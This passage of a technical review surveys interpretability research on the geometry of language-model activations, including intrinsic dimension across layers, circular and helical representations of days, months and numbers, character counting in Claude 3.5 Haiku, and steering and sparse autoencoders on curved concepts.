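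For text, Mabrok measured intrinsic dimension in six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The two-neighbour estimates peaked between 19.2 and 22.1, at 40–60% of model depth. A related method that uses more neighbours gave peaks of 23 to 30 and final values of 11 to 17. Mabrok calls this profile an hourglass, although it is widest in the middle. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) reports similar dimensions, about 20 to 25, for the paths that activations follow during reasoning, regardless of subject and model size.

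Mabrok takes the low dimensions as confirmation that the activations occupy a low-dimensional manifold. But he assumed a manifold to interpret the estimates, and the method returns a number for any set of distinct points. With his sample of about 1,800 activations per layer, Gaussian noise in 768 dimensions would give an estimate of roughly 150. An estimate near 20 is therefore good evidence that the activations are far from such noise, but they could lie on crossing pieces, in clusters or near a curved surface. Mabrok suggests repeating the estimate at several distances, which is a better check. If the estimate changes substantially, the data do not lie on a single well-defined manifold.

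His evidence for gentle curvature has a similar weakness. He measures the share of variance in a small neighbourhood that lies outside the best-fitting flat space, and finds about 0.00001. The parabola (t, t²) for t between −1 and 1 has 21% of its variance outside its best-fitting line, but multiplying its first coordinate by 1,000 reduces that share to below 0.000001. So a low value may mean only that a few directions dominate the variance.

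### Can the dimension really rise?

Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, interpret the peak as a phase in which the model forms abstract representations of its input. Schulte and Rügamer object that the true dimension cannot rise from layer to layer here, just as it cannot in a ReLU network. Almost all the components of a network are Lipschitz maps, which increase the distance between two points by at most a fixed factor and so cannot increase dimension. Yet estimates from the last token of each of 10,000 prompts rose in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates do not track the true dimension, even in relative terms.

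The theorem is correct, but it applies to a layer's complete input. For a transformer, that means the activations of all tokens together, whereas these measurements use one token's activation. Attention can add information from other tokens to that activation and raise its dimension. For example, if two tokens carry independently varying numbers a and b, the last token's activation at first depends only on b and has dimension 1. If attention copies a into it, its dimension becomes 2, even though the two tokens together had dimension 2 from the start. The same can happen to an average over tokens. Some of the early rise in dimension could therefore be real.

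Prompts of limited length produce only finitely many activations, and a finite set has dimension 0 at every layer, so neither reading can be literally right for text. The estimates are better understood as describing how the distances between sampled activations are distributed. They are useful for comparing layers under the same sampling, but they cannot be used to count a concept's latent variables.

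### Nearly linear steps between layers

Razzhigaev and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, fitted a linear map from each layer's activations to the next layer's. The fit scored 0.99 out of 1, but the score fell when they removed the residual connection, which adds each layer's input to its output.

Residual connections make it easy to get a high score. If a layer adds an update one tenth as long as its input, then predicting no change gives a squared error of about 1% of the representation's squared length. Valeriani and colleagues found a related effect in the larger ESM-2 models, where consecutive layers in the low-dimensional part of the network shared over 90% of each protein's nearest neighbours.

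Small departures from linearity can still accumulate across layers. For example, if the points (x, 0) with x between −1 and 1 pass through 48 layers that each add 0.1x² to the second coordinate, the straight segment becomes the parabola y = 4.8x². The best linear map from any layer's input to its output captures at least 99.7% of the variance, but the best linear map from the first layer's input to the last layer's output captures only 14%.

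If the steps between layers were exactly linear and invertible, a concept whose representation is curved in one layer would also have a curved representation in the next.

### What changes direction with depth

None of these quantities moves in one direction through the whole network:

| Measurement | Early layers | Middle layers | Near the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path curvature, GPT-2 XL and Gemma-2-27B | High | Lowest | Rises again on average |
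| Estimated dimension, six text models | Rises | Highest | Falls |
| Estimated dimension, ESM-2 | Highest | 5 to 7 | Rises |

In GPT-2 XL, Mabrok's estimated dimension peaks around layer 20, and King and colleagues' sentence paths are straightest around layer 23. The two studies used different texts, but sentence paths appear to be straightest at about the depth where the activations as a whole look most complex. Straightening is therefore a poor guide to whether the concept sets have become simpler.

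The late rise in curvature probably comes from next-token prediction. The last layer's activation has to determine the probabilities of the next token, which can change completely from one position to the next. After "New", the most likely next token may be "York", and after "York", a comma or a verb. The path through the activations at successive positions therefore has to change direction sharply.

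The shape of the curvature profile is likely to carry over to larger models, since it holds from 82 million to 27 billion parameters and in three model families. The amount of curvature is harder to extrapolate, because the logarithmic trend comes from five GPT-2 models, and King and colleagues describe larger models as untested. The largest text models with dimension estimates here have about 8 billion parameters.

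Today's frontier models are larger than these, and many have also had extensive further training on reasoning and following instructions. Hosseini and colleagues deliberately chose a version of Gemma without such training. Some frontier models also use mixture-of-experts layers, which can make activations jump. Anyone could repeat the measurements on large models with public weights, but only the companies that own closed models could repeat them on those models.

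## Shapes found for particular concepts in language models

The texts used to measure change across depth mix thousands of concepts. To find the shape of a single concept, researchers change one variable, such as the day of the week, and look at how the activation at some layer changes.

In early work from 2023, as Engels and colleagues recount, Marks and Tegmark reported a linear direction for whether a statement is true, and Gurnee and Tegmark reported linear directions for quantities such as latitude and longitude. These results don't rule out curved representations, because a weighted sum of coordinates can recover a value from points on a curve as well as on a line. Modell later found that Llama 2-7b represents dates and places on shapes that curve through several dimensions.

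### Circles for days and months

Engels and colleagues wanted to distinguish features that need two dimensions from pairs of one-dimensional features. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two groups, a and b, that meet one of two conditions. Either a and b are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or b is zero on one part of the inputs, as when each breed of dog has its own direction. Any other feature is irreducible.

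A circle with points spread evenly around it is irreducible. Its coordinates x and y are not independent, because y must be 0 when x = 1, and the same is true after any rotation. No line contains more than two of the points, so no coordinate is constant over a sizeable share of them.

Whether a concept counts as reducible can depend on how many dimensions are examined. If the days of the week were seven exact points in general position, they would span six dimensions, and any six of them would lie in a five-dimensional flat subspace. The day of the week would therefore count as reducible in the full space. Engels and colleagues instead applied their tests to planes, where a line passes through at most two corners of a heptagon.

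To find candidates, they grouped the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary by similarity and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, three of the groups showed the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in order around a circle. Out of 1,000 groups, these ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively on the combined tests for irreducibility. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured intensity, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

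The causal check used questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 about days and 143 about months. GPT-2 correctly answered only 8 about days and 10 about months, although it also has the circles.

Engels and colleagues then replaced the activation at the day's token with an artificial one. They placed it at a different day's position on the fitted circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as inserting the full activation from a question about the other day.

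### Helices for numbers

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reported that models add numbers with periodic features. Low frequencies give the approximate size of the answer, and high frequencies give properties such as whether it is even. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined such features with a straight line. They modelled the activation for a number a as a weighted sum of

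a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

They call this a generalized helix. The numbers 17 and 27 have the same position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so they differ only along the line and on the circle with period 100. For whole numbers, sin(πa) is always zero, so the "circle" with period 2 is two points, one for even numbers and one for odd.

They found the periods by applying a Fourier transform to the output of GPT-J's first layer. To test the fit, they gave the model an addition problem with the wrong first number, replaced the activation at that number's token with the fitted activation for the right number, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. The table shows the rise at the best layer.

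| Inserted at the number's token | a + b | a divided by 5, rounded down | a × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real activation | 8.34 | 5.48 | 7.86 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 4.55 | 5.16 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 | 4.25 | 4.85 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 | 5.24 | 6.65 |
| Powers of a up to a⁹ | 3.09 | 4.55 | 4.84 |

For addition, the helix recovers most of the effect. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect, so the form is not flexible enough to fit arbitrary data. For multiplication and division, nine principal components do better than the helix, so the helix must miss something the model uses for those tasks. Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B also have helical representations.

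The last row tests whether each coordinate is a polynomial in a, not whether the numbers lie on an algebraic set. A polynomial of degree 9 cannot alternate a hundred times between one value for even numbers and another for odd numbers. Without the line, the circles form an algebraic curve because all four periods divide 100, and polynomials of degree 10 are enough to define it. Adding the line makes the curve non-algebraic, for the same reason that the sine wave is not algebraic.

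### Months added in base 10

Llama-3.1-8B has both circles for months and helices for numbers. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) investigated which it uses to work out the month six months after August. The model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than rotating August half a turn around the circle of months.

Feucht and colleagues copied part of the layer-18 activation from one prompt to another. When they copied it from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied it from a question about August into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. The copied part has circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, but none with period 12. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in that layer, carry out the addition for numbers, months, weekdays and hours.

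This result may be compatible with the earlier intervention. Engels and colleagues changed the activation at the day or month token, where Feucht and colleagues also found a circle. Later layers may use that circle to identify the month in the question without using it to do the addition. At the last token, where the model computes its answer, no reliable circle appears until layers 22 to 25.

### Counting characters in a line

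Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) give the most complete account of a curved representation in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to compute how many characters the current line contains, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word fits. In one example, the lines are 50 characters wide and the current line has 42 characters. The model correctly predicts a line break if the next word should be "aluminum" and continues the line if it should be "tin".

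Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages formed a twisting curve, even though a linear probe after layer 1 predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among the 150 averages, and in the first three, the curve looked something like a helix.

The model uses this six-dimensional subspace. Removing it made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" example, replacing the average for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line, even when only the six-dimensional part was replaced.

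Several attention heads, which are parallel units in an attention layer, build the curve together. The outputs of the important heads in layer 0 each lie close to a ray, and only their sum is curved. Heads in layer 1 refine the curve. From layer 0 to layer 3, the curve bends more sharply instead of straightening, as the model's estimate of the count gets more precise.

### Why bending helps

A network has to keep 150 counts distinguishable despite noise, without using very long vectors or too many dimensions. Suppose no vector can be longer than 1. If the counts are evenly spaced on a straight segment from −1 to 1, neighbours are 2/149, or about 0.013, apart. Evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, they are 2 sin(π/150), or about 0.042, apart, which is about three times as far.

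Two more dimensions allow the circle to ripple. Let θ be the angle for a count, and use the vector

(cos θ, sin θ, cos 7θ, sin 7θ)/√2,

which still has length 1. Neighbouring counts are now 0.21 apart.

| Arrangement of 150 counts | Dimensions | Distance between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Straight segment | 1 | 0.013 |
| Circle | 2 | 0.042 |
| Circle with seven ripples | 4 | 0.21 |
| Perpendicular vectors | 150 | 1.41 |

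The disadvantage is that the rippled curve comes back near itself. Points for counts that differ by 11 are 1.45 apart, but points for counts that differ by 21 are only 0.61 apart. The reach falls from 1 for the circle to about 0.3. With more dimensions, the curve can bend just as much while staying farther from itself.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's curve has the same kind of ripple. The similarity between two averages falls as their counts get further apart, becomes negative, and then rises again. Gurnee and colleagues show that this happens whenever one takes vectors that are similar only to their neighbours and keeps just the few dimensions that best preserve those similarities.

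They also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, each attracted to its near neighbours in the sequence and repelled by all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve.

### Comparing two curves

Bending also lets the model compare the current count with the line width. The token at the end of each earlier line represents that line's width on a separate curve. An attention head multiplies the activations of the current token and each earlier token by learned matrices, then takes the dot product of the results. The head attends more to earlier tokens with larger dot products.

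Suppose both quantities lay on a circle, with count i at angle 2πi/150 and width k at angle 2πk/150. If the matrices rotated the count forward by five characters, the dot product would be

cos(2π(k − i − 5)/150),

which is largest when exactly five characters remain. No head could do this with two straight representations. The dot product would then be proportional to i × k, which grows with either number and has no peak at a particular difference.

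Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that compare the current line's character count with the line width. Before a head's matrices act, the cosine similarity between the count and width vectors is at most about 0.25, and it is highest when count and width are equal. After the matrices of one such head act, the similarity is close to 1 where the width is slightly larger than the count. The head therefore attends strongly to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full.

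One head cannot distinguish all the values, because its output is about the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Other heads rotate the curve by different amounts, and the sum of their outputs separates every value. This sum lies on a curve that is mostly in a plane, with two components capturing 92% of the variance.

Near its end, the network represents the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word as curves in almost perpendicular subspaces. Both curves bend only moderately, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit on the line from those that don't. A boundary fitted to averages ranked a randomly chosen line break above a randomly chosen other token 91% of the time on real data.

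The researchers used their account to predict a way to make the model err. Some of the attention heads that attend to the previous line break also attend to the characters @@, which mark positions in files that list changes to code. Inserting @@ into the "aluminum" text disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 other two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

### Ten features or one curve

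Gurnee and colleagues first detected the model's count of the characters in a line using a tool related to sparse autoencoders. The tool found ten features, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. At most counts two features are active, and as the line grows, one fades while the next gets stronger.

The features describe the same points as the curve. Each feature has a direction, and a weighted sum of two neighbouring directions gives a point between them, which moves along the curve as the weights change. Such sums can reach every point on a flat circle exactly, but when a curve twists, each pair of directions covers a piece in a different plane, and the path has a kink where two pieces meet. Gurnee and colleagues saw mild kinks near the feature directions, but the ten features still reproduced the 150 averages closely.

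The features are easier to discover because researchers don't have to know in advance what to look for. The researchers first made little progress using probes alone, partly because they were probing for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. Once they knew the variable, the curve gave a simpler explanation, because a single rotation replaces a long list of interactions between count features and width features.

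The curve is close to a sum of pure waves, which explains at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components. A curve made exactly of waves with whole-number frequencies would be algebraic, but the fit here is only approximate because the ranges of the features widen as the count grows, which regular waves cannot reproduce.

### Finding a curve under other information

The character count is easy to isolate because it is active on nearly every token of a wrapped text. A song's release year is harder to isolate, since the activation also represents the song's title, singer and much else. Modell assumes that these contributions add up, so that the activation for a work released in year z is φ(z) plus a part that depends on everything else, and aims to recover the curve φ.

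His method, the Manifold Probe, has two stages. The first finds the smooth function of the year that a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates can predict best, then finds more such functions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If years lay on a circle, it would find a cosine and a sine. The second stage regresses the activations on each function to find the direction in which they vary with it. The estimated curve is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its function.

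Modell applied this to layer 16 of Llama 2-7b, using 29,503 songs, books and films released between 1950 and 2020, and 17,381 places in the United States. He fitted the probe to half of each collection and tested it on the other half. Some of the resulting functions were easier to predict than the year or the coordinates. For places, weighted sums could approximately pick out many individual states. Adding vectors that follow the time curve influenced which release year the model gave, which is evidence that the model uses the curve.

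The method assumes that a work's year is independent of its other properties. If the older works were mostly books and the newer ones mostly songs, the difference between books and songs would become part of the time curve. Testing on held-out works would not reveal this, because they would have the same imbalance.

### What averages and projections can hide

All these studies chose variables whose order was already known, and they often chose a convenient range of values. In GPT-J, the first principal component jumps at 100, so the helix for 0 to 99 does not simply continue to larger numbers. Engels and colleagues found few interpretable features of more than one dimension, and they don't know whether their method missed some or there are few to find.

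The average of a set of activations can fall at a point where there are no activations. Suppose a model had only three separate states for the length of a line, "short", "medium" and "long", and was in each one with a probability that depended on the count. The average for each count would then move smoothly from one state to the next, and 150 averages would trace a curve through a region with no activations.

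Claude 3.5 Haiku must have more than three states for the character count. Probes on its individual activations estimate the count with a typical error of 5 characters, while three equal states would give an error of at least 14. But ten equal states could give an error as low as 4.3, so the probes' error is consistent with either ten separate states or a continuous curve.

Principal components can also make a jagged path look smooth. Suppose a path joins 150 points by steps of equal length, each perpendicular to all the others. It turns through a right angle at every point and fills 149 dimensions, much like the path of the moving edge. Yet its first six principal components capture 91% of its variance, and its position along each of them traces a smooth wave. The 95% of variance captured for character counts is therefore weak evidence of a smooth curve. The interventions are better evidence,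 because they show that the six-dimensional part controls the model's behaviour.

### Seven points on a circle

Seven items can be arranged around a circle in 360 different orders, ignoring direction. Finding the days of the week in calendar order is therefore good evidence that the model encodes their order, even if it took some searching among planes to find. But it gives little reason to think that the model represents a continuum, because a closed curve can pass through any seven points.

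Engels and colleagues looked for values between the days, as Olah had suggested. In layer 30 of Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated this with clock times, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They found shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the circle. The model appears to represent the hour separately from the day instead of as a position between two days.

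When the prompt left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations mostly stayed on the line from the centre through one of the two days, so they did not fill the gaps either. They moved 21–27% closer to the centre when the two days were equally likely.

Gupta and colleagues also collected 49,678 short excerpts from web pages, each ending in the name of a day. In the plane of the circle, activations for the same day were typically scattered over 0.65 times the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 times the radius apart. The averages form a neat circle, but the concept set for Tuesday overlaps those for other days.

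Most of this scatter comes from the preceding text. The researchers replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six, which gave seven activations with identical context. They then subtracted the average of the seven from each one. This reduced the scatter to 0.23 radii, and seven separate clusters appeared. Context therefore shifts the whole circle without rotating it much.

These results favour seven separate states over a continuous ring. Days of the week may be an unusually easy case for finding separate states because there are only seven. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work.

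## Tests by use: steering and sparse autoencoders on curved concepts

Two common interpretability tools treat concepts as straight directions. Steering adds a vector to a model's activations to change its output, and a sparse autoencoder breaks each activation into a few directions from a large dictionary. If concepts lie on curves, both tools should make predictable errors, and methods that follow the curve should do better. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 largely match these predictions, although some of the results would look much the same if the concept were a set of separate points.

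### The straight path across a circle

The usual steering vector is a difference of means. Goodfire explains that a researcher can make one for truthfulness by averaging the activations for several true statements and subtracting the average for similar false ones. Adding α times this vector moves an activation along a straight line, and α = 1 moves the false average to the true average.

On a circle, that line is a chord. Suppose the twelve months sit evenly around a circle of radius 1. The chord from January to July passes through the centre, where no month's activation lies. The midpoint of the chord from January to April is 0.71 from the centre, while the midpoint between neighbouring months is 0.97 from the centre, almost on the circle.

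The model's output along a chord depends on how its later layers use the activation. Suppose a month's log-odds are proportional to the dot product of the activation with that month's position on the circle. Along the chord from January to July, the probabilities even out until all twelve months are equally likely at the centre. January is the most likely month before that point and July after it. Along the chord from January to April, February and then March becomes the most likely month, and the probabilities are only slightly more spread out than on the circle.

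If the months lay on a flat circle, the output would therefore jump suddenly only between opposite months. But if every month had its own perpendicular direction, moving along the line from January to April would lower January and raise April without raising February or March, so the output would jump from January to April too. Jumps between values that aren't opposite suggest that the values occupy many dimensions, but such jumps can occur without a smooth curve.

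### Days, months, letters and ages

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight and curved paths in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer. They then fitted a smooth curve through these averages in order, within a 64-dimensional subspace.

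They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens combined. The average outputs for the seven days also form a loop, because the model gives most of its remaining probability to the days next to the right answer.

For each pair of values, Wurgaft and colleagues then replaced the activation with each of 50 points along either the curve or the straight line, and measured how far the outputs strayed from the curve of natural outputs. Their measure is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as their overlap shrinks. They also checked whether distances between activations matched distances along the output curve.

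| Task | Straying, curved path | Straying, straight path | Correlation of distances, curved | Correlation of distances, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The curved path strayed less, by a factor of about 2.8 on average. Probability moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday along the curved path. Along the straight line, it jumped between values that aren't neighbours, and unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single value of the concept near the middle of the line.

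The curved path has a built-in advantage because it passes through the average for every value on the way. At Wednesday's average, one would expect the model to answer "Wednesday". A path of straight segments from each day's average to the next would have the same advantage, even though it has corners.

Bhalla and colleagues steered layer 19 of the same model along paths of this kind. They sorted temperatures, colours and other ordered concepts into five to ten groups, averaged the activations in each group, and moved in a straight line from each average to the next. They tracked the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" for temperature, and of colour names after a hex code for colours. The outputs changed smoothly and predictably, which shows that smooth changes in the output don't require a smooth path. They did not compare these paths with a single straight line, so the experiment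 does not show that the path has to pass through the averages in order.

The correlations of 0.999 are also less impressive than they look. If a hundred random points in a high-dimensional space are all about equally far apart and we join them in numerical order, the path from point 20 to point 50 is about 30 steps long wherever the points are. Two unrelated sets of such points would therefore have almost perfectly correlated path lengths, even though their straight-line distances would be almost uncorrelated.

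A reverse experiment gives better evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues started from a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, without requiring them to lie on the activation curve. The activations they found were closer to that curve than to the straight line. For days, the curve accounted for 77% of the variation in these activations, against 42% for the straight line. The figures were similar for months and letters, but only 47% and 24% for ages. The score excludes departures in directions where the activation curve does not extend, so it probably overstates the match.

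### Two dimensions and a car

Curved steering also worked on surfaces. Like Hosseini and colleagues, who used a larger grid, Wurgaft and colleagues gave a language model texts that recorded random walks on a 5 × 5 grid of words. They then fitted a surface to the model's average activations for the 25 positions. Steering along one coordinate of this surface moved the model's predictions along a row of the grid, and steering along the other moved them along a column. Steering along a straight path again made the predictions jump between distant positions.

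In the same paper's measurements of Goodfire's model of the car in the valley, distances along the activation curve correlated at 0.99 with distances between outputs, while straight-line distances correlated at only 0.06. The straight-line correlation is low because the curve folds back on itself, and the model's activations are similar for a car at the left wall and a car near the goal.

However, the "output" in this comparison is a set of probabilities that the researchers calculated from the distances between the activation and the average activation for each position. It doesn't depend on the picture the model draws. Some agreement between the two curves is therefore built in, so the predicted frames are more convincing evidence.

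### The mean and spread of a list of numbers

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied quantities that can vary more finely than days or letters, which take only a few values. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, such as one with mean 500 and standard deviation 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely matched that distribution.

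The average activations for means from 300 to 700 lay along a curve, as did those for standard deviations from 20 to 200. Sarfati and colleagues then tried to change the last-layer activations for lists with mean 300 so that the model would predict numbers around 500. Adding half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300 gave predictions with the right mean but much too wide a spread. Moving along the fitted curve kept the predictions close to the intended distribution.

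This failure is surprising, because the last-layer activations for exact bell curves of equal width should lie on a straight line, as calculated earlier, so the halfway point should give a bell curve centred on 500. The tails may explain the difference, though the researchers did not test this. In a true bell curve with mean 300 and standard deviation 100, the number 700 is about 3,000 times less likely than 300. If the model never made any number more than 400 times less likely than the peak, the halfway activation would give 300 and 700 each 37% of the probability of 500, instead of 14%. (This ignores a rescaling that the model applies just before its output.)

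The wide predictions also resemble ones the model makes without steering. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the numbers from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 partway through a list, the model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. A wide prediction can therefore be natural just after a list changes, even if it looks unnatural for a stable list. Similarly, splitting the probability between Monday and Thursday is unnatural after a sum with one right answer, but reasonable after "She comes on Mondays and Thursdays".

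### Curves that do not add up

Many methods assume that different variables contribute additively to an activation. Sarfati and colleagues tested this for the mean and standard deviation. They fitted one curve to the activations as the mean varied, with the standard deviation fixed at 100, and another as the standard deviation varied, with the mean fixed at 500. To predict the activation for any other combination, they started at the point for mean 500 and standard deviation 100 and added the displacement along each curve. The predictions differed clearly from the true average activations.

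The formula for the normal distribution suggests why, at least for the last layer. With mean μ and standard deviation σ, the log-probability of a number y is

(μ/σ²)y − y²/(2σ²) + constant,

so the activation has to encode μ/σ² and 1/σ². At the starting point, μ/σ² is 0.05. Raising the mean to 700 adds 0.02, and raising the standard deviation to 200 subtracts 0.0375, so adding both changes gives 0.0325. The correct value is 700/200² = 0.0175. With a standard deviation of 200, the value 0.0325 corresponds to a mean of 1,300, which is outside the range of numbers in the lists.

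Every pair (μ/σ², 1/σ²) in this calculation lies in a plane, so curvature does not explain the failure to add. Curves for single variables can therefore fail to add up even when the complete set of activations is flat, and knowing each curve separately is not enough to reconstruct the surface they belong to. But mean and spread are two properties of one distribution, so this result is weak evidence about unrelated variables, such as a song's release year and its singer.

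Sarfati and colleagues mention a different way to decompose activations, the Minkowski representation hypothesis, which Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025. Under this hypothesis, a concept is a convex region, such as a filled triangle whose corners are typical examples, and an activation is the sum of one point from each of several regions. The decomposition isn't unique. If two concepts each contribute a number between 0 and 1, a total of 1.2 could be 0.5 + 0.7 or 0.2 + 1.

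Steering can help distinguish a convex region from a curve, because a convex region contains every straight line between its points. If the months filled a convex region, the midpoint between January and July would be a valid activation, perhaps for a text that leaves the month open. The failures of straight-line steering are evidence against a convex region only if the model also handles such points badly when the text is ambiguous.

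### Covering a curve with directions

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation as a weighted sum of directions, where a few weights are positive and the rest are zero. It can represent a circle in two different ways.

A sparse autoencoder can represent a circle in two ways. It can span the plane that contains the circle. Three directions 120 degrees apart are enough for this, because every point in the plane is a sum of non-negative multiples of two of them. It can also tile the circle with many directions, each active only on a short arc. If one of n evenly spaced directions is active at a time, the largest error on a circle of radius 1 is sin(180°/n), which is 0.71 for four directions, 0.38 for eight and 0.13 for 24.

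Bhalla and colleagues call the first solution capture and the second shattering. They also describe an intermediate state, dilution, in which several overlapping directions are active at each point and no small group accounts for the whole curve. They first looked for these solutions in artificial data, where each data point was a sum of points from four shapes, out of 48 that included circles, spheres and Möbius strips. Small groups of directions captured the shapes best when the autoencoder could use about four directions at a time, and the autoencoder diluted the shapes when it could use many more.

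They then trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text. None captured the curves compactly. Adding directions kept improving the reconstruction of a curve well beyond the number of dimensions it occupies. In the case of calendar years, some directions were active for every tenth year and so encoded the last digit, while others carried information about the decade.

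Goodfire researchers found a curve in a language model that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". A sparse autoencoder divided this curve among 23 directions. Their automatically generated labels include words beginning with "Hor", human evolutionary history, and the word "Corporate" in titles. It is hard to guess from these labels that the directions have rhyme in common.

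Sparse autoencoders do preserve the curves, however. Most of those in the main analysis reconstruct about 85% to 90% of the variance in the activations, and autoencoders with very different directions give similar coordinates for positions along the same curve. The problem lies in interpreting single directions. Increasing the weight of one direction may push the activation off the curve, and Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is one reason steering with single directions is often unreliable.

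They also tested ways to find which directions belong together. Grouping directions that point the same way, as Engels and colleagues did, failed to separate days, colours and temperatures, so that search may have missed some multidimensional features. Grouping them using statistics on which directions are active together worked better. With these statistics, they also found a curve nobody had been looking for, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

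Tiling is weak evidence that a concept is continuous, because an autoencoder would likely also learn one direction for each day of the week if the days were seven separate clusters.

### When a curve uses up the dictionary

A larger dictionary should represent rarer concepts, but it might instead cover the common curves more finely. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, work out when this would happen. They assume that the i-th most common feature has frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and that giving n directions to a curved feature reduces its error to n^(−β).

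The next direction should go wherever it reduces the total error most. Adding it to a very common curve that already has n directions reduces the error by an amount proportional to 1/n^(1+β). Using it for the i-th feature, which has none yet, reduces the error by an amount proportional to 1/i^(1+α). The two reductions are equal when i is roughly n^((1+β)/(1+α)). If β is smaller than α, the exponent is below 1, and the number of features found grows more slowly than the dictionary. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, for example, a dictionary ten times as large finds only about seven times as many features.

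Michaud and colleagues simulated a case where only the most common feature is curved and the rest are single directions. With β much smaller than α, a dictionary of 100 million directions captured just 3 million features, because nearly all the other directions were used on the curved feature.

A one-dimensional curve is unlikely to do this. If one direction is active at a time, the squared error on a circle falls as 1/n², so β is 2. For a set of intrinsic dimension m, β is about 2/m, which drops below 0.5 only when m is more than 4. This estimate ignores the penalty on the weights, and nobody knows α for real models.

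Variation in strength may also prevent tiling. When Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on points at distances between 0.5 and 2 from the centre, the autoencoders did not tile, and extra directions soon stopped helping. This is probably because a direction becomes active when its dot product with the activation exceeds a threshold, so the arc it covers changes with strength. With a threshold of 0.9, it is active within 26 degrees of its own direction on a circle of radius 1, within 63 degrees on a circle of radius 2, and nowhere on a circle of radius 0.5. The circles for days in language models do vary in strength, which makes tiling less likely there. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether tiling affects real sparse autoencoders.

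### Where straight lines are good enough

A short piece of a smooth curve is nearly straight. If two points on a curve with radius of curvature R are a distance c apart, the straight line between them departs from the curve by about c²/(8R), so halving the distance cuts the gap to a quarter. Steering from one month to the next along a straight line should therefore work about as well as following the curve.

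Straight steering also ends in the right place, since adding the difference of means takes January's average exactly to July's. A researcher who wants the model to output "July" may not care about the points in between. A concept with two values, such as true and false, has no intermediate averages to fit a curve through. Wurgaft and colleagues mention a 2025 finding by Bigelow and colleagues that where a concept's representation is straight, steering raises the concept's log-probability in proportion to the amount added.

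Linear probes work on curves too. In Sarfati and colleagues' experiment, probes identified which of nine means a list came from with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. But they used a separate direction for each mean. A probe trained to tell a mean of 300 from one of 350 worked well only on means near those two, and it got worse as the means moved further away.

The concepts people most want to steer are also the least tested. Wurgaft and colleagues chose concepts whose order they already knew and whose values the model states in its next token. They don't know whether refusal or sycophancy lies on a curve, or what the steps along it would be. Both steering papers and both papers on sparse autoencoders come from Goodfire and its collaborators, and the company argues publicly for methods based on curved representations. Replications by other groups would make the results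 more convincing.

### What smooth steering shows

When a model's output changes smoothly and in order along a curve, the later layers must treat nearby points as similar values and points further along as later ones. This shows how the model uses its activations, which is what someone needs to know to control it.

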